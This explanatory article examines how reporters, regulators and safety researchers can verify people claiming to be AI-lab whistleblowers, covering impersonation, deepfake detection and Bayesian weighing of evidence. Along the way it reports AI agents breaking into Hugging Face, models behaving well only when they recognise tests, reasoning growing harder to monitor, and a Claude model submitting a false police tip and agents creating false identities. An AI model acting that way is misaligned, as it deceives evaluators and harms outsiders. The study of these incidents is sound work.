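# Verifying claimed whistleblowers from AI labs when insiders are easy to impersonate

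## What has to be checked when someone claims to be an AI lab insider?

A whistleblower is a person who discloses wrongdoing or danger that their own organisation has kept quiet. In the AI industry, whistleblowers come from AI labs, the companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Someone who approaches a reporter, an official or a researcher with a story from inside a lab may be an employee, a former employee or an outsider. Forging a staff badge or an internal memo now takes minutes, as a hoaxer showed in early 2026 with a false story about a food-delivery company. Until someone has checked, such a person is a "claimant", and whoever hears the claim and has to judge it is the "recipient".

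The gravest allegations concern hidden model behaviour, which is something a model does, or that its developer trained it to do, that the developer knows about and has not disclosed. Suppose a lab tests whether its model will help a user forge a prescription. The model recognises the exam format of the questions and refuses every time, but it helps when the same request comes up in an ordinary conversation. The safety score is then little evidence of how the model behaves with customers. If the lab's staff have measured that gap and the company publishes only the score, the behaviour is hidden. Some models do recognise tests. Mikita Balesni, until recently a safety researcher at OpenAI, was one of the first people to notice such models, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni from October 2026.

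An allegation of this kind contains two claims, that the model behaves as described and that the company knows. An outsider can sometimes test the first claim on a released model. The evidence for the second is in company records and staff members' memories.

Customers who use a model through a website or a programming interface do not see its training data, the lab's internal tests or unreleased versions. Labs also run new models internally before releasing them, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous even at that stage. Outside evaluators sometimes get more access than customers. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR (2026) test internal models, read their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and review unpublished evidence. The companies had no editorial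 control over the resulting report, but each could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, so an evaluator may know more than it is free to publish.

Outsiders sometimes discover problems without an insider's help. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the commentary, OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until external investigators found it. The three writers are advocates who help AI whistleblowers, and they chose the examples to make a case. Outsiders had a reason to investigate these incidents because the agents had touched other people's computers, but they would have no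 similar evidence to follow if a model behaved well only in tests.

### Five separate questions

A recipient who asks "is this person for real?" is asking several things at once.

1. **Identity.** Is the claimant who they say they are?
2. **Access.** Could a person in that post, with those permissions, at that date, have learned what they allege? A recruiter at a lab is a genuine employee and may know nothing about how it trains its models.
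3. **Authenticity.** Are the documents, screenshots or recordings what they appear to be, from the stated author and date, and unaltered?
4. **Truth.** Does the model behave as the claimant alleges, and did the company know?
5. **Direction.** Is somebody else steering the claimant? It could be a rival firm, a foreign state, an investor betting against the company, or the lab itself, curious to see how a recipient treats leaks.

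Intelligence officers use the term "bona fides" to cover a source's identity, access and freedom from outside direction. These questions are easy to confuse because a yes to one seems to help answer the next. A convincing badge makes a memo seem more credible, and a convincing memo makes the allegation seem more credible, but a badge is no evidence of how a model behaves.

Confirming that someone is an insider does not establish that their claim is true, as the case of Blake Lemoine shows. Lemoine was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, and his work included testing for discriminatory language in LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had not yet opened to the public. He came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, and *The Washington Post* reported his claim in June 2022. Google confirmed that he worked there, put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him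 the next month. He also published a transcript of his conversations with the model, which he acknowledged editing for readability. Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. Most AI researchers who commented agreed, since a system trained on enormous amounts of human writing will produce fluent talk about feelings whether or not it has any.

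Lemoine's job gave him very little advantage on the point at issue, because his claim was an interpretation of a conversation, and anyone could read the transcript and form a view. Being an insider adds weight to a report of something only insiders can see, such as a test result or an instruction from a manager. It helps to ask which parts of a story depend on the claimant's position.

The opposite case, a false insider with a true story, takes little skill. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information published an article about security concerns over the technique behind Astra, OpenAI's newest model. The next morning anyone could have written to another reporter, posed as an OpenAI engineer and warned that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The warning would have been correct. Koch and his co-authors note that OpenAI's own technical document describes the model as harder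 to monitor, and Korbak worked on finding the cause of the decline. A reporter who confirmed the warning before checking the sender's identity would have learned nothing about the sender, and would have been wrong to trust that sender's next message.

A source who provides real documents can also be secretly working for someone else. In 2016, someone using the online name Guccifer 2.0 gave American reporters internal Democratic Party files, many of them authentic, and claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker. US prosecutors later charged that Russian military intelligence officers ran the persona. Even a source acting alone can use an authentic document to support a false allegation, for instance by leaking a test report about a fault that the lab fixed before release.

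### A case with no doubt about identity: OpenAI, autumn 2026

Some insiders avoid the identity problem by speaking under their own names. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and that several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. The dismissals at OpenAI a few weeks later show that much can remain unresolved even when the insiders' identities are known.

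After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, METR's technical point of contact; Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. A spokesperson first said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three replied on 8 October in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The next day the company repeated the charge and, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported, added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

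OpenAI has published no specifics about the dismissals. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The only public accounts of why each researcher was dismissed come from the researchers' own posts and letter. The last column below lists records that could be used to check each account.

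| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Reply | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR (told to him verbally, not in writing) | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape | His messages to METR; the rules in force on each date |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | The company gave her the access for recruiting; she asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | IT requests; mailbox logs; her report to the executive |
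| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He coordinated the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The material he shared; the recollections of those executives |

The identity of the three is not in dispute, because OpenAI named them publicly. Their access is nearly as clear, because OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which implies that they had it. Nobody has questioned that the letter is theirs, and OpenAI has not said publicly that anyone was directing them. The disagreement is entirely about what they did and whether the rules allowed it. OpenAI holds nearly all the records that could settle it, and METR has its own side of the correspondence.

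Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its internal policies for the investigation "in real time". If so, part of the dispute may be about whether sending the messages broke a rule, even if both sides describe the messages accurately. The letter's main claim about AI models is that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and the researchers quote OpenAI's chief scientist in agreement. They deny being the source for The Information's article and write that they do not know who was.

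On 23 October EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described two irreconcilable accounts. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or narrow its work with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, probed OpenAI's internal monitoring system for weaknesses. This is some evidence that OpenAI and METR had not broken completely, though the exercise may have begun before the firings.

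OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, after it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over a memo he had shared with outside researchers. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, a blog round-up from that year, qualifies its account of the details with "at least according to Leopold". Such one-sided accounts are common because a former employee is often free to give a version of events, while an employer may have legal or privacy reasons to withhold a personnel file. The employer's silence therefore does little to confirm either side's account.

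### Journalists, regulators and safety researchers

What counts as enough proof depends on who is asking and what they can do next.

Journalists can publish a claim, but they cannot compel anyone to provide evidence for it. They owe accuracy to readers, confidentiality to a source who has been promised it, and a chance to reply to the company they accuse. Because publication is hard to undo and they may have to defend the story in court, they need most of their proof before they publish.

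Regulators are in nearly the opposite position. Where a statute gives them the authority, they can demand documents, question staff and inspect systems, so a tip need only justify opening an inquiry. The evidence supporting a fine or an order then comes from the company's own files, and the case may not rely on the claimant's word at all. But regulators must stay within their legal remit and treat the company fairly, and an agency with no authority over AI models can do little even with an excellent tip. Depending on the country, going to an official may also give a claimant better legal protection than going to the press.

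Safety researchers, whether at universities or at organisations such as METR, can run experiments on the model, which most reporters and many officials cannot do. For them, good proof is a result that another team can reproduce, and the claimant's identity hardly matters. Their weakness is that they depend on the labs for access. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that the depth of its access let it make a statement about risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. An evaluator that depends on such access risks losing it by acting on an unauthorised leak from a lab. A lab employee who reads Korbak's account may also hesitate over even authorised contact.

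Outside evaluators are also targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that intruders had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to check whether a supposed insider is offering information or seeking it, because posing as an insider is an easy way to find out what an evaluator knows.

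### The two errors

A recipient can mistakenly accept a false insider or turn away a real one. Both mistakes are separate from being wrong about the allegation. Google confirmed who Lemoine was, so reporters did not get his identity wrong, but his claim still failed to persuade.

Accepting a false insider as genuine hurts the recipient quickly and publicly, through a retraction, a wasted investigation or a lawsuit. It also hurts the lab and any employees suspected of a leak that never happened. It hurts genuine insiders later, when they approach recipients who have become wary.

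Recipients see almost none of the harm from turning away a real insider. It falls first on the claimant, who may have risked a career for no result, and then on people who use the model or whom it can harm. Other staff may hear about it and keep quiet. Because recipients usually never discover the mistake, they learn far more from experience about trusting impostors than about rejecting real insiders. Sympathy can instead incline them to believe a claimant. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a journalist admits to a natural sympathy for people inside companies who warn of problems that have not happened yet.

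A little arithmetic makes the trade-off explicit. Let *p* be the probability that the claimant is genuine, *F* the cost of acting on a false insider and *R* the cost of turning away a real one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and turning the claimant away has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Acting is the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *R*).

If a false story would do four times as much damage as a missed one, a reporter whose accusation rests on the claimant's word should be at least 80% sure that the claimant is genuine before printing it. For an official deciding whether to spend two days on preliminary enquiries, the threshold falls to 5% if missing a real insider would be nineteen times worse than wasting the two days. If both think a claimant is 30% likely to be genuine, the official should make the enquiries, but the reporter should not print the accusation.

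The figures are invented. Under the formula, if recipients count only their own losses, *R* shrinks towards zero and the threshold rises towards certainty. They then turn away almost every real insider who cannot offer perfect proof.

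## How cheaply can an insider be faked, and who does it?

When posing as an insider gets easier, more people can try it, so *p*, the probability that a given claimant is genuine, may fall even before the recipient checks anything. How hard it is depends on how much the recipient asks for. An impostor who sends two emails from an anonymous account needs only text, while one who agrees to a video call, shows a badge and sends a memo has to produce all three and keep them consistent.

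The table compares the effort before generative AI, roughly before 2022, with the effort at the end of 2026. The times are rough estimates.

| What the impostor needs | Before generative AI | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent technical text | A writer who knew machine learning, or weeks of study | Minutes with a chatbot |
| A photo of a staff badge | A picture of a real badge, editing skill and an hour or more | A prompt and some retouching, in minutes |
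| Internal documents | Hours or days of writing and layout | Minutes for a draft; much longer to get checkable details right |
| A voice | An actor, or long recordings of the person to be imitated | Seconds or minutes of recorded speech and a cheap subscription |
| Live video | An actor who resembled the person | A gaming computer and about an hour of setup |
| An online history | Months or years of posting, or a stolen account | Minutes for the content; the impostor must still buy the account's age or wait for it |
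| Knowledge that is not public | Theft, bribery or a real insider | The same, with faster guessing |

### Text, badges and documents

Clumsy language used to expose many false personas. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast described people who had to post online as particular kinds of American, such as a black woman of a certain age or a young right-winger. They sometimes got the slang wrong, so they copied other people's posts, and investigators caught some of them that way. A language model can write new text in the right register, which removes both problems. It also has plenty of lab writing to imitate, because AI labs publish long technical reports and their researchers post a great deal.

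The nearest thing to a market price for a fake badge is the price of a fake identity document. *Inside the Underground Site Where 'Neural Networks' Churn Out Fake IDs* (Cox, 2024) described a service that sold realistic pictures of identity cards for $15. Cox used one to pass the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. A lab badge is easier to fake than a passport because its design is not public and most people who are sent a picture of one have never seen a genuine badge.

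A chatbot can draft a false memo in about the time it takes to describe one. It is harder to make the memo agree with facts an insider could check, such as who reported to whom in March, what the team called the project, and which version of the model existed on the memo's date. An impostor who doesn't know these facts must leave them out or invent them, and invented details go undetected only while the recipient has nothing to compare them with.

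### Voices and video

In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a system that could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording. Commercial voice-cloning products soon followed. Consumer Reports assessed six of them in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful safeguard against cloning a voice without the speaker's consent.

An impersonator needs to clone a voice only if the recipient knows how the real person sounds, perhaps from a conference talk. If the claimant is a stranger, any natural-sounding voice will work.

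Video remained hard to fake for longer. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about US$25 million after a video conference in which every other participant, including the finance chief, was fake. Police believed the criminals had made the footage beforehand from public recordings, so a few unexpected questions might have exposed them. That defence had weakened by April 2025, when Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an in-house demonstration of a false face that moved in real time. A researcher with no experience of image manipulation, using a five-year-old computer, took 70 minutes to create this synthetic identity for job interviews. Unit 42 did not report trying it on an actual employer, but a video call is now a low barrier for an impostor with an afternoon to prepare.

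### Online history and inside knowledge

A fake profile is easy to create, though it is hard to give it a history. Fortune (2024) described a pro-Chinese news site whose reporters did not exist outside it. A researcher found that their names matched no known journalists working in China and that their photographs showed signs of AI generation. A model can write ten years' worth of posts in an afternoon, but the platform will show the date they were posted. An impostor also cannot easily add a name to the programme of a 2023 conference, or to a paper whose co-authors would notice.

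An impostor can either buy an old account or use a real employee's name and public history. Using a real employee's name is free, and it defeats any check that only confirms that the employee exists.

Generative AI helps impersonators least with information that isn't public, because a model trained on public text has no record of what a manager said in Tuesday's meeting. Impersonators can still use it to assemble job adverts, court filings and staff posts into something that resembles inside knowledge, and to guess at what is missing. Recipients sometimes supply the rest by asking questions that contain the answer. A reporter usually can't check what the manager said either, so in a first conversation an invented detail may work as well as a true one. Hackers who have read a lab employee's email can answer questions that would stop an ordinary hoaxer.

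### How well do people and software detect fakes?

On average, people are barely better than chance at detecting deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, and the margin of error for each included 50%.

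People were somewhat better at detecting fake voices, at least those made with older generators. Mai and colleagues played English and Mandarin clips to 529 people in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), and the listeners spotted the fakes 73% of the time. Hearing examples beforehand barely helped. Barrington, Cooper and Farid found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025) that listeners recognised cloned voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. When comparing a clone with the real speaker, listeners thought they were the same person about 80% of the time.

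By 2022, people could not reliably tell synthetic photos of faces from real ones. In an experiment by Nightingale and Farid (*AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, 2022), 315 participants sorted real from synthetic faces with 48% accuracy. Another 219, who received training and feedback, reached 59%.

For live text chat, the best-known test is *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* by Jones and Bergen (2025). Nearly 300 participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and a model at the same time, then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when the experimenters had told it to adopt a particular human persona. A similar model from the same company would have been little use to an impostor with only minimal instructions, but an impostor can write more detailed ones for free.

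People who use chatbots heavily for writing can be unusually good at spotting AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed 300 articles to such people, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one. A newsroom could probably find five people like that on its staff. The study used whole articles, though, and a claimant's first message may be only three sentences long.

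Deepfake detectors are less accurate on fakes found online than on older test collections. Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested open-source detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024. Scores on a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from genuine material were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the older collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Text detectors can also mistake human writing for AI output. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of them as AI-generated. Many researchers at AI labs learned English as a second language, so these tools could wrongly flag a real insider's writing.

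All of these experiments used generators older than today's, so a recipient today would probably do worse than the people tested. Even a perfect detector could not establish whether the sender is an insider. A genuine insider has good reason to run a message through a chatbot, so that colleagues cannot recognise the writing style, and to disguise their voice on the phone. Synthetic text or audio is therefore weak evidence of an impostor. A synthetic document is much stronger evidence, unless the claimant has said openly that it is a reconstruction.

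### Spies who want access

The clearest documented case of someone posing as an AI lab employee is in *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), an analysis by the security company Proofpoint of a group it calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. In February 2026 the group wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, posing as a senior Anthropic employee. According to Markovic's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026), the subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". There was a bitter public argument at the time about the US military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so an analyst in the field might well have expected such a message.

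In July, the group impersonated Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. The first emails invited the target to join a fictitious advisory committee or to contribute to a Senate report. The group sent a link only after the target replied. It led to an imitation of Microsoft's file-sharing service and a false login window. The page passed whatever the victim typed, including the one-time security code, to Microsoft's real servers. It was designed to capture the session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, so that the group could enter the account without the password.

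Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that the operation had fewer than ten targets. Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, notes that Proofpoint named no victims, did not say whether the group had got into any account, and did not directly tie the activity to the Chinese government. China denies conducting cyber espionage. The case therefore shows an attempt but no known success. The group posed as an insider to start a conversation and get into the analyst's account, not to plant a story.

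Spies have long posed as people in authority. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) covers suspected Chinese hackers who posed as the chair of a congressional committee on China during trade talks. Other state-backed groups pose as the people who would receive a disclosure, writing to experts as journalists who want a comment.

Cruder impersonation happens on a much larger scale. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) reports that over three days in April 2026, somebody posing as Anthropic emailed people at more than 2,000 organisations, claiming that their accounts had broken the rules. Patient, tailored deception used to be rare because it needed a human operator for each target, but human operators are becoming less necessary. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), a Russia-linked espionage group used AI to automate much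 of its work, including phishing.

### Political operations that stage whistleblowers

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian influence operation that specialises in false whistleblowers. Researchers at Clemson University traced its early work to 2023. Typically, a supposed insider or victim first makes an accusation in a video. An obscure or invented news site then publishes the story, and sympathetic accounts spread the article as if it were real reporting. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, counted 77 operations by the group between August 2023 and March 2025.

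The group made some of these videos without AI. In 2024, according to Microsoft, it used an actor to play the victim of a hit-and-run that it falsely blamed on Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for US president. The story appeared on a website for a made-up San Francisco television station.

Another video from that campaign is closer to the problem of a false lab insider. A man calling himself Matthew Metro accused Tim Walz, Harris's running mate and a former schoolteacher, of abusing him as a student. A search for the name and the school would have seemed to support him, because a real Matthew Metro had attended the school where Walz taught. The real Metro told *The Washington Post* by phone that the man was somebody else, but by then the video had drawn millions of views. US intelligence officials attributed it to Russian influence actors, and researchers who spoke to *Wired*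 linked it to Storm-1516.

The same method would suit an operation against an AI lab, because employees' names and job titles are often on public profiles and viewers could not check the allegation themselves.

Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, targets people who verify claims. CheckFirst, a Finnish research company, and the nonprofit Reset Tech found in 2024 that its operators had contacted more than 800 organisations, mostly newsrooms and fact-checkers. The operators sent emails pointing to fabricated videos and images and asked, in the tone of a worried citizen, whether they were real. In a 2025 follow-up, the researchers counted 587 separate pieces of content over about eight months, up from 230 in the preceding year, and linked the increase to consumer AI tools. Some of the videos used cloned voices of real academics.

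Overload can succeed even if no one believes its fakes, because checking them takes up fact-checkers' time and published debunkings carry them to new audiences. A flood of fake lab insiders could harm genuine ones in the same way, even if recipients rejected every impostor. Reporting channels therefore need a way to sort large numbers of messages with little effort.

### People who want money or publicity

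In July 2026, a fake publicist called June Barton emailed a reporter at the news site Futurism about a wellness app, then followed up when the reporter didn't answer. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the full-size version of Barton's portrait still carried the watermark of a website offering free AI-generated faces. Her employer's web address redirected to Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm that was using a roster of fake publicists. The app was real, and its founder said he had not known about the deception. A recipient who checks only the client will therefore miss that the person speaking for it may be invented, even if the client is real and honest.

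Forged company news has a longer history and a much larger payoff. In August 2000 Mark Jakob, who had bet that shares of the electronics company Emulex would fall, sent a false press release through a wire service where he had once worked. It announced that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its profits. News services repeated it, the price dropped by about 60% within minutes, and Jakob made roughly $240,000 before the authorities caught him.

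Bloomberg fell for a similar trick in November 2016. Relying on a forged announcement, it reported on its terminals that Vinci, a French construction group, had found serious accounting irregularities and dismissed its finance director. Vinci's shares fell by about 18% before the company could deny it. The French markets regulator later fined Bloomberg €5 million for publishing without checking, and an appeal court reduced the fine to €3 million. The forgers, who had no generative AI, needed a plausible email, a lookalike web address and a false contact number.

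Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are both listed companies, so someone posing as an insider at either could also profit by betting against the shares. A natural story to invent would be that a flagship model behaves dangerously and the company knows it.

Other impostors want a salary, and a few become real insiders in the process. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean software engineer who was using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, and his photograph was a stock image altered with AI. KnowBe4 caught him when he began loading malicious software onto his company laptop. If he had contacted a reporter that week, his badge would have been genuine and the company could have confirmed his employment. Others can buy false identities from AI-powered services, which Anthropic (2025)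 describes in a case study in its report on the misuse of its models.

### False reports that nobody intended

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a made-up witness tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website where Philadelphia police collect information about old killings. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case." In it, the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the site, at around the right time, and asked police to get in touch if that was relevant.

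Anthropic explained in a report of 9 October, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), that it had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out filling in a form. Although the model's purpose would have made no difference to a detective who read the tip, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to mislead anyone. The company added that further analysis might change this view.

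The tip contained an error that a careful reader could have caught: the website gave no description of a perpetrator for anyone to match. The model also asked police to contact it but left the name and contact fields empty. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the site's records marked the message as spam and that it never went forward for investigation. That was lucky for the police but is worrying for anonymous sources, since a real witness who was afraid to leave a name might have written much the same three sentences.

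Anthropic discovered the episode on 28 September, 72 days after the submission. Police learned of it only when the company told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), or on 8 October according to Anthropic's note. The police found no breach of their systems, called the delay "unacceptable" and demanded that technology companies stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring detects such behaviour.

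The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found in 2026 that AI agents had created false identities during a test. The institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. These results show what agents can do, but they are poor evidence of how often an agent in ordinary use will write to a regulator under an invented name. The Philadelphia tip is more worrying in that respect because it required only a form and an oversight in the instructions, without a hostile operator or an elaborate scenario.

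### Has a fake AI lab whistleblower deceived anyone important?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a fake AI lab whistleblower deceiving a regulator or a major newsroom. TA419 posed as a lab employee, but did so to obtain login credentials. The food-delivery hoaxer convinced a large online audience, but he claimed to work for a delivery company, and a reporter exposed him by checking his evidence.

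This offers little comfort, because a successful deception would look like any other story with an anonymous source, and regulators seldom publish the tips they receive. The Vinci forgery came to light within minutes because the company could flatly deny that it had dismissed its finance director. A lab's denial that it hid a model's behaviour would be less convincing, since a guilty lab would deny it too, so a false story of that kind could survive for months.

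Such impostors may still be uncommon. Someone who wants to damage a lab can quote its real employees, several of whom have criticised their companies by name. Researchers may also test a detailed allegation about a released model, which could expose a hoax. But nobody has published a count of how many self-described lab insiders turn out to be false. Cheap tools mean there could be many, and recipients can only find out by checking their own records of past claimants.

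## How much does one piece of evidence prove?

A staff badge supports a claimant's story only if genuine insiders are more likely than impostors to be able to show one. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely a genuine insider is than an impostor to produce it. If 80% of genuine insiders could send a photo of a badge and only 2% of impostors could, the ratio would be 80 ÷ 2, or 40. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't help either way, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against the claimant.

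The ratio is only half of what a recipient needs. The other half is the base rate, the share of all incoming claims that come from genuine insiders. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines the two, and it is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claimant is genuine before the recipient sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

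### A badge before and after cheap forgery

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 people tell a newsroom that they work at AI labs, and 4 of them do. The prior odds that any one claimant works at a lab are 4 to 196, or 1 to 49, a probability of 2%.

When badges were hard to forge, a badge had the ratio of 40 given above. It raised the odds that its holder was a genuine insider to 40 to 49, a probability of about 45%. This matches the counts, since about three of the four genuine insiders and about four of the 196 impostors could show a badge.

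If instead 60% of impostors can show a badge, the ratio falls to 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33, and a claimant with a badge has only about a 2.6% chance of being genuine. About 118 impostors now have badges, alongside the same three insiders. If easy forgery also makes impostors ten times as numerous, the prior odds drop to 1 to 490, and the chance that a claimant with a badge is genuine falls to about 0.3%.

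A harder test can make up much of the loss. The newsroom might ask about something inside the lab that it can check with another employee. If half of genuine insiders pass and only 1% of impostors do, the test has a ratio of 50, and passing it raises the probability that the badge-holder is genuine from 2.6% to about 58%. With ten times as many impostors, the probability after passing would be only 12%.

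Half of the genuine insiders fail this test, perhaps because they worked on another team. Failing only about halves the odds that someone is genuine (50 ÷ 99), so it is a poor reason to dismiss a person who has other good evidence.

### Two documents from one tool

The example can multiply the two ratios only because it assumes that forging a badge does not help anyone pass the test. The ratios for a badge and a memo can't be multiplied this way if both were made with the same image generator.

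Suppose 80% of genuine insiders can send a badge, and the same people can also send a memo. Among impostors, 10% have a tool good enough to forge both. A genuine insider is then 8 times as likely as an impostor to be able to send the badge, and still only 8 times as likely to be able to send both, because anyone who can send one can send the other. If the odds that the claimant is genuine start at 1 to 49, receiving both items raises the probability to 14%. A recipient who treated the items as independent would multiply the two ratios to get 64 and wrongly put the probability at 57%.

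The correct ratio for the memo compares how likely genuine insiders and impostors are to send it, given that they have already sent a badge. Here the ratio is 1, so the memo adds no evidence that the source is genuine.

Even genuine pieces of evidence can share a single source. A hacker who breaks into one employee's mailbox can take a real memo, organisation chart and photo of a badge, but together these prove only that somebody got into the mailbox. Two claimants may also be the same person, or may have heard the same rumour. Independent corroboration is support from a source or record that does not derive from the claimant. A recipient can often check for it by asking how the second source came to know.

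### Evidence that costs an impostor more

The economist Michael Spence explained much of why some kinds of evidence keep a high ratio while others lose it, though he was studying employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that education can separate good applicants from poor ones only if it is easier for the good ones to get. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

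In his main example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and able workers are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs less able workers *y* and able workers *y*/2, counting effort and time as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *y\** raises a worker's pay by 1. That raise exceeds the cost of the education for less able workers only if *y\** is below 1, and for able workers only if *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, although education makes nobody more productive in the example.

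A piece of evidence separates real insiders from impostors if being believed is worth the trouble of producing it for an insider but not for an impostor. Generative AI has made many kinds of evidence easy enough to fake that an impostor would find it worthwhile. Being believed is also worth more to some impostors than to others. A prankster may give up after an afternoon's work, while an intelligence service might spend months on the same deception, so evidence that screens out pranksters may not screen out an intelligence service.

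Some common requests are riskier for real insiders than for impostors. A real employee who photographs a badge could be identified and fired, while a forger doesn't face that risk. If only 30% of genuine insiders send a badge photo because the rest are afraid, and 60% of impostors send one, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the photo is evidence *against* the claimant. Demanding extra proof also burdens honest claimants. In Spence's example, raising the education requirement from 1.2 to 1.8 gives the employer no new information and puts a greater burden on able workers.

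Fluent text, badge photos, uncheckable memos, voices, live video and new online profiles have largely lost their extra cost for impostors.

Spence borrowed the political scientist Robert Jervis's distinction between signals, which people can alter, and indices, which they cannot. A person's face used to be close to an index, but on a video call it is now a signal that is easy to fake.

Other signals may still cost an impostor more:

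- Non-public details that the recipient can check elsewhere.
- A work history that former colleagues confirm, provided they confirm that this claimant is the person they knew.
- Specific advance notice of several unannounced events. One correct prediction is weaker, because an impostor can send different guesses to different reporters.
- A sworn statement under a verified name, if the claimant is within reach of a court that punishes perjury.

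Research on police interviews gives some support to the first of these. According to *The verifiability approach*, a review of the lie-detection method of the same name, liars who want to seem honest give plenty of detail but prefer details they think nobody can check. Truth-tellers give more checkable details. But a chatbot can fill a story with checkable facts from public sources, so a recipient should give credit only for checkable details that were not already public.

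Instructions for reproducing a model's behaviour belong in neither group, since a successful test supports the allegation whoever sent them.

### Can a recipient tell by looking and listening?

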